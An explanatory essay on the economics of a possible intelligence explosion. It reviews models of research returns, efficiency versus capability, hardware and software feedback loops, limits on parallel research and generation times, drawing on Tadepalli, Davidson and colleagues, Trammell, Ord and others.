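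### Cheaper AI labour and the remaining human tasks

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 October 2026, centres on a distinction that a single index of capability does not capture. Efficiency improves when AI systems do their existing research tasks more cheaply, and capability improves when they take over tasks that only people could do before. Tadepalli shows that self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

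If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the remaining human tasks hold research back. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of work, but the same computers have to spread their effort over all of them. Tadepalli derives a separate return for each:

r_E = g_ν / g_I

r_C = k s g_h / [(1 − σ) g_I]

Acceleration requires both returns to exceed one. In the first equation, g_ν is the growth of AI output per unit of inference compute at a fixed quality, and g_I is the growth of research input, which he measures by staff. His rates of 0.92 log points a year for g_ν and 0.86 for g_I give an r_E of 1.07.

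Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives a growth rate g_h of 1.93. He attributes 46% of this growth (s) to software and the rest to compute. The parameter k describes how quickly longer tasks become rare. At his value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61, these inputs give an r_C of about 3.45.

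To allow for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on published estimates:

| Return | Central value | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability, r_C | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose and is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the draws.

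The efficiency result is close to the threshold. Half the weight in his growth rate comes from a study of falling inference prices, and the other half from three estimates based on training, which measure a different kind of efficiency. Using the price study alone would give an r_E of 1.36. If the denominator, growth in research input, were 1.15 log points a year, which is Ho and Whitfill's figure with experimental compute included, r_E would fall to 0.80.

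The capability result has a wider margin but depends on a small sample. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, of which only 15 took longer than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. If instead research tasks could not replace each other at all, r_C would fall to about 1.3. Both changes together would lower it to about 0.5.

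Tadepalli's central estimate is compatible with the 9% figure from Cunningham and colleagues. They ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough today, while his condition describes what happens eventually if the trends continue. AI can add too little research now and still add enough later, when people do a much smaller share of the tasks. His model excludes the case in which AI systems do every task, and it counts superhuman research judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

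### The data the authors want from laboratories

Growth in efficiency accounts for 45% of the variance in whether Tadepalli's draws produce acceleration, more than all his other inputs together. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Cunningham and his co-authors also put this rate on their list of figures that AI companies could measure and share:

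| Requested data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Research spending by input, with a matching price index | Growth in research input and the weight of AI labour |
| Staff numbers by role and seniority | Growth in human research labour |
| Randomized trials of more capable models | The gain in research productivity per index point |
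| Efficiency gains at several training scales | How much better algorithms raise capability |

They also ask what share of technical advances AI systems produce and how well these systems perform on real training problems, since benchmarks leave out much of the work. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no leading laboratory systematically reports what share of its research is automated, how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

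Companies have a reason to keep such data secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers move faster. Even those who saw that evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the company would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks.

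## From research returns to economic growth

The calibrations for AI software either hold the stock of computers fixed or take its growth as given. In the wider economy, AI could also help design better chips and generate the income that pays for them. Growth models include these effects, but they require values for many parameters besides r, some of which are assumed.

### Computing as capital in research

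In an early estimate, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) treated AI as a tool for scientists, not a replacement for them. They asked how much deep-learning research depends on capital (here, computing) compared with labour. They collected data on the performance of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and the computing each used. To measure each team's skill, not just its size, they trained a neural network on the publication records of machine-learning authors. They then estimated how progress on two vision tasks depended on computing and skill.

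From the results, they calculated that a company using deep learning in a competitive research sector would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering research. In 2020, US universities spent about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software.

Capital intensity matters because the number of scientists grows with the population, while capital grows with investment. Besiroglu and colleagues added capital to the Jones law. If λ_K and λ_L are the elasticities of progress with respect to capital and labour, and n is population growth, technology grows in the long run at the rate:

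g_A = n (λ_K + λ_L) / (β − λ_K)

The capital elasticity appears twice because capital contributes to research, and the resulting technology raises output, which funds more capital. In one illustration, Besiroglu and colleagues take β = 0.5 and λ_L = 0.4 from earlier studies. With those values and population growth of 1% a year, technology grows by 0.90% a year if capital makes up 6% of research spending, and by 1.74% if it makes up 30%. Their own estimates imply that productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as the US average of the past 70 years.

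Only the two input elasticities come from data on deep learning. The growth effect also requires the rest of US research to adopt deep learning and become as dependent on computing as image recognition. Even the capital elasticity may be too high for estimating growth, because a larger training run usually makes a classifier more accurate whether or not it produces an idea that others can use. The model also rules out explosive growth by assuming that λ_K is smaller than β. As λ_K approaches β, the formula gives ever faster growth.

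### Software returns in the GATE model

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), AI takes over workers' tasks. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software, which together determine the stock of effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms). More effective compute lets AI systems do more kinds of tasks and more work on each. A hypothetical planner divides the extra output between consumption and further investment to maximize the present value of households' consumption.

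For software research, GATE sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, so r is 1.25. The research input is investment, so with a higher r, efficiency grows faster for a given growth in spending. If spending on software research doubles every two years, efficiency on a balanced growth path doubles every 1.6 years with an r of 1.25 and every 2.4 years with the Stockfish value of 0.825. Slower software progress leaves the economy with less effective compute, so AI automates tasks later, output grows more slowly and less money is available for further investment. The planner can partly compensate by buying more chips, but the model makes it costly to expand chip production quickly.

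An r of one has no special role in this chain, because better hardware and higher investment also add effective compute. How a change in r affects output therefore depends on many other settings, such as how much compute full automation requires and how easily AI can replace people in each task. GATE leaves out shortages of training data and efficiency gains that depend on scale. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, so it does not cover AI systems that speed up research in other fields.

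### Research sectors that help one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector raises the productivity of research in others. Better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, who can improve the design of chips, and better chips run still more AI workers. The paper calls this a technological feedback loop. In a second, economic feedback loop, AI workers raise output and society spends part of the increase on more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

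A simplified example with two research sectors, software and hardware, shows how the loops combine. The supply of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and the chip budget, which is assumed to be a fixed share of output. Suppose AI does all software research, 5% of the tasks in hardware research and 5% of the tasks in the production of goods and services. In software, r is 0.8. In hardware, r is roughly five, based on the period from 1971 to 2014, when an 18-fold increase in semiconductor researchers kept chip density doubling about every two years.

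The table shows what happens after the supply of AI labour doubles. Acceleration continues only if the resulting improvements more than double that supply again.

| Feedback included | Additional factor | Total increase in AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software research, fully automated | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Hardware research, 5% automated | 1.19 | 2.07 |
| Production, 5% automated | 1.04 | 2.14 |

Software alone falls short of a doubling, because twice the research input eventually raises software efficiency by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.74. In hardware research, doubling the labour for 5% of the tasks raises total input by only 3.5%, but with an r of five this eventually makes chips 19% better. Multiplying the two gains gives slightly more than a doubling, and the economic loop adds a little more.

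If f_S, f_H and f_Y are the automated shares of tasks in software research, hardware research and production, the condition for explosive growth in this example is:

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_Y > 1

With the values above, the sum is 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 1.10. Acceleration is therefore possible with software returns below one when the stock of computing can also grow. In this example, software returns only have to exceed 0.70.

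Growth in compute also reduces the discount for experimental compute. With Ho and Whitfill's values for OpenAI, the software loop is only about 0.32 on a fixed stock of chips. If better chips and a larger budget also provide more compute for experiments, the example passes the threshold once AI does about 7% of the tasks in hardware research and production.

The published model covers more channels but needs the same kinds of information. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues list the labour share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. They took the returns from Bloom and colleagues and from the 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

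If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, growth in the model becomes explosive once only 13% of tasks are automated. The two-sector example gives a similar threshold, about 15%, because one improvement in AI labour helps every sector. Automating a hardware research task moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. Growth also rises steeply before the threshold, and automating 8% of tasks is enough to double its long-run rate.

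The result is sensitive to the hardware estimate. If r for hardware were two instead of five, the sum in the example would fall from 1.10 to 0.95 and growth would not explode. Bloom's count of semiconductor researchers is disputed, and past returns may not last as chips approach physical limits.

Forethought has also judged chips more likely than software to sustain acceleration. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. Forethought made these qualitative judgements before the 2026 paper and based them on then-unpublished mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden.

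### A singularity within six years

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Output then becomes infinite within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. In their column, they cite a stock of AI computing that has doubled every seven months since 2022 and the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

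The starting speed and the returns to research come from data, but the automated shares of 100% and 5% are assumptions. Davidson and his co-authors call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration. They write that output may take many decades to become infinite when the combined loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold, so passing the threshold is not enough by itself to establish when this would happen.

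The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks in tasks that only people can do. It combines tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more AI labour in a few tasks can always make up for a lack of human labour in the rest. If AI does 5% of the tasks and its labour supply grows a hundredfold, output from all tasks rises by 26%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead, output rises by about 5%, and even unlimited AI labour would raise it hardly any further.

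The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have studied such weak links. As AI labour becomes abundant, each additional unit adds less because the tasks still done by humans limit the total, so the feedback loops weaken as they run. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and agree that it is important to the economics of AI. They answer that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the dampening. In the example, the 5% would have to keep rising.

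This reply relies on an assumption about the speed of automation rather than one about substitution. Tadepalli finds a similar condition for AI research alone, where growth eventually slows if the share of tasks that need people shrinks too slowly. He estimates how fast longer tasks become automatable, but there is no similar estimate for chip factories or the whole economy.

### Extrapolating the Jones law

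Economists have mostly fitted the Jones law to research inputs that grow by a few percent a year. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario for automated AI research, the input rises 900-fold almost at once. Inputs at AI companies have roughly tripled every year, which is closer to this scenario, but the data cover only a few years.

Steady growth does not determine λ, so it provides little evidence about the effect of such a jump. A 900-fold increase in input makes progress 59 times as fast if λ is 0.6, but only about eight times as fast if λ is 0.3.

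The law also puts no limit on parallel work, so at a λ of 0.6, a field whose efficiency doubles every nine months could double it in one day with about 11,000 times as many researchers.

### Limits to parallel research

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. He argues that no number of engineers with today's tools can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, could let them test more changes at once.

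Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which includes anything that helps researchers divide their work, run it side by side and combine the results. One example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount of effort that this technology can put to use. He thinks effort was usually the scarcer of the two in the past. Automation could reverse this by making effort grow much faster.

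The outcome then depends on how quickly the limit rises:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | Explosion as in the conventional model |
| Slower than those inputs but faster than the technological frontier | Slower explosion |
| Just fast enough for exponential growth | A higher growth rate that does not keep rising |

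In a simplified version, each 1% gain in software efficiency A raises the limit by φ percent, and the limit is already below the available effort. Effective input then grows with A^φ instead of A, and the condition for acceleration becomes φr > 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so φ must exceed 0.83. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last at φ = 1, about 3% less at 0.9, and about 1% more at 0.8.

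In Trammell's model, software still cannot accelerate on fixed inputs if the historical r is below one, but an r above one no longer shows that it will.

Trammell gives two reasons why the limit may bind in AI research. Training runs contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs directly. He expects this to raise the limit once, by a large amount, after which a fast-growing population of AI researchers could reach it again.

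Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI systems could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and developers could make their thinking more varied. He objects to the usual evidence, especially when people use it to predict timing. Economists have barely studied how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger teams of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. Fixing the time would help distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

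### The time around the loop

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, makes a related argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The growth models use continuous equations, in which every improvement instantly speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls this interval the "generation time".

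If the generation time is fixed, capability cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. A system that starts with a capability of 2 and squares it every year reaches 65,536 after four years and more than four billion after five.

Ord derives two conditions for a singularity. The generation times of infinitely many rounds must add up to a finite total, and capability must grow without limit over those rounds. The second condition is much easier to meet, because a fixed increase in capability each round is enough. If the generation time does not approach zero, no increase per round is large enough to produce a singularity.

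His illustration comes from a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. After four years, the speed is infinite. If instead no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings still happen on the same schedule, in a little under four years. At the four-year mark, computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start, but their speed then doubles every month, an increase of about 4,000-fold a year.

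Ord considers such a minimum very likely. He expects growth to accelerate while generation times fall, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit on capability. Generation times also vary widely between the loops. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, developing a better pretraining method can take months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, hardware research contributes so much because its returns are high, but those returns may arrive slowly.

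Eth and Davidson had considered part of this problem before Ord's paper. They discussed AI systems that shorten the training of their successors, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Ord agrees that this could produce a singularity if it continued forever, but expects training time to reach a minimum. Davidson and Houlden's simulation does not depend on infinite growth, because it stops at an assumed limit on software efficiency.

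Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite in reality. A model with a singularity can still describe a limited period well. In 1993, for example, the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years, and his equations for this produced hyperbolic growth. The six-year figure from Davidson and colleagues is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how long their continuous model can apply.

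The argument also affects what an estimate of r can show, even without a generation time. Suppose each AI researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, A, so that dA/dt is proportional to A ln A. As long as A is above one, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is greater than one, so the growth rate keeps rising. But the elasticity falls towards one quickly enough as A grows that A never becomes infinite in finite time. In the Jones law, by contrast, the elasticity is constant, so any value above one leads to a singularity.

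Ord therefore concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from returns measured over a limited range without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He considers an elasticity above one to be limited evidence for an explosion, especially since small errors matter so much near the threshold. He proposes that AI companies report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
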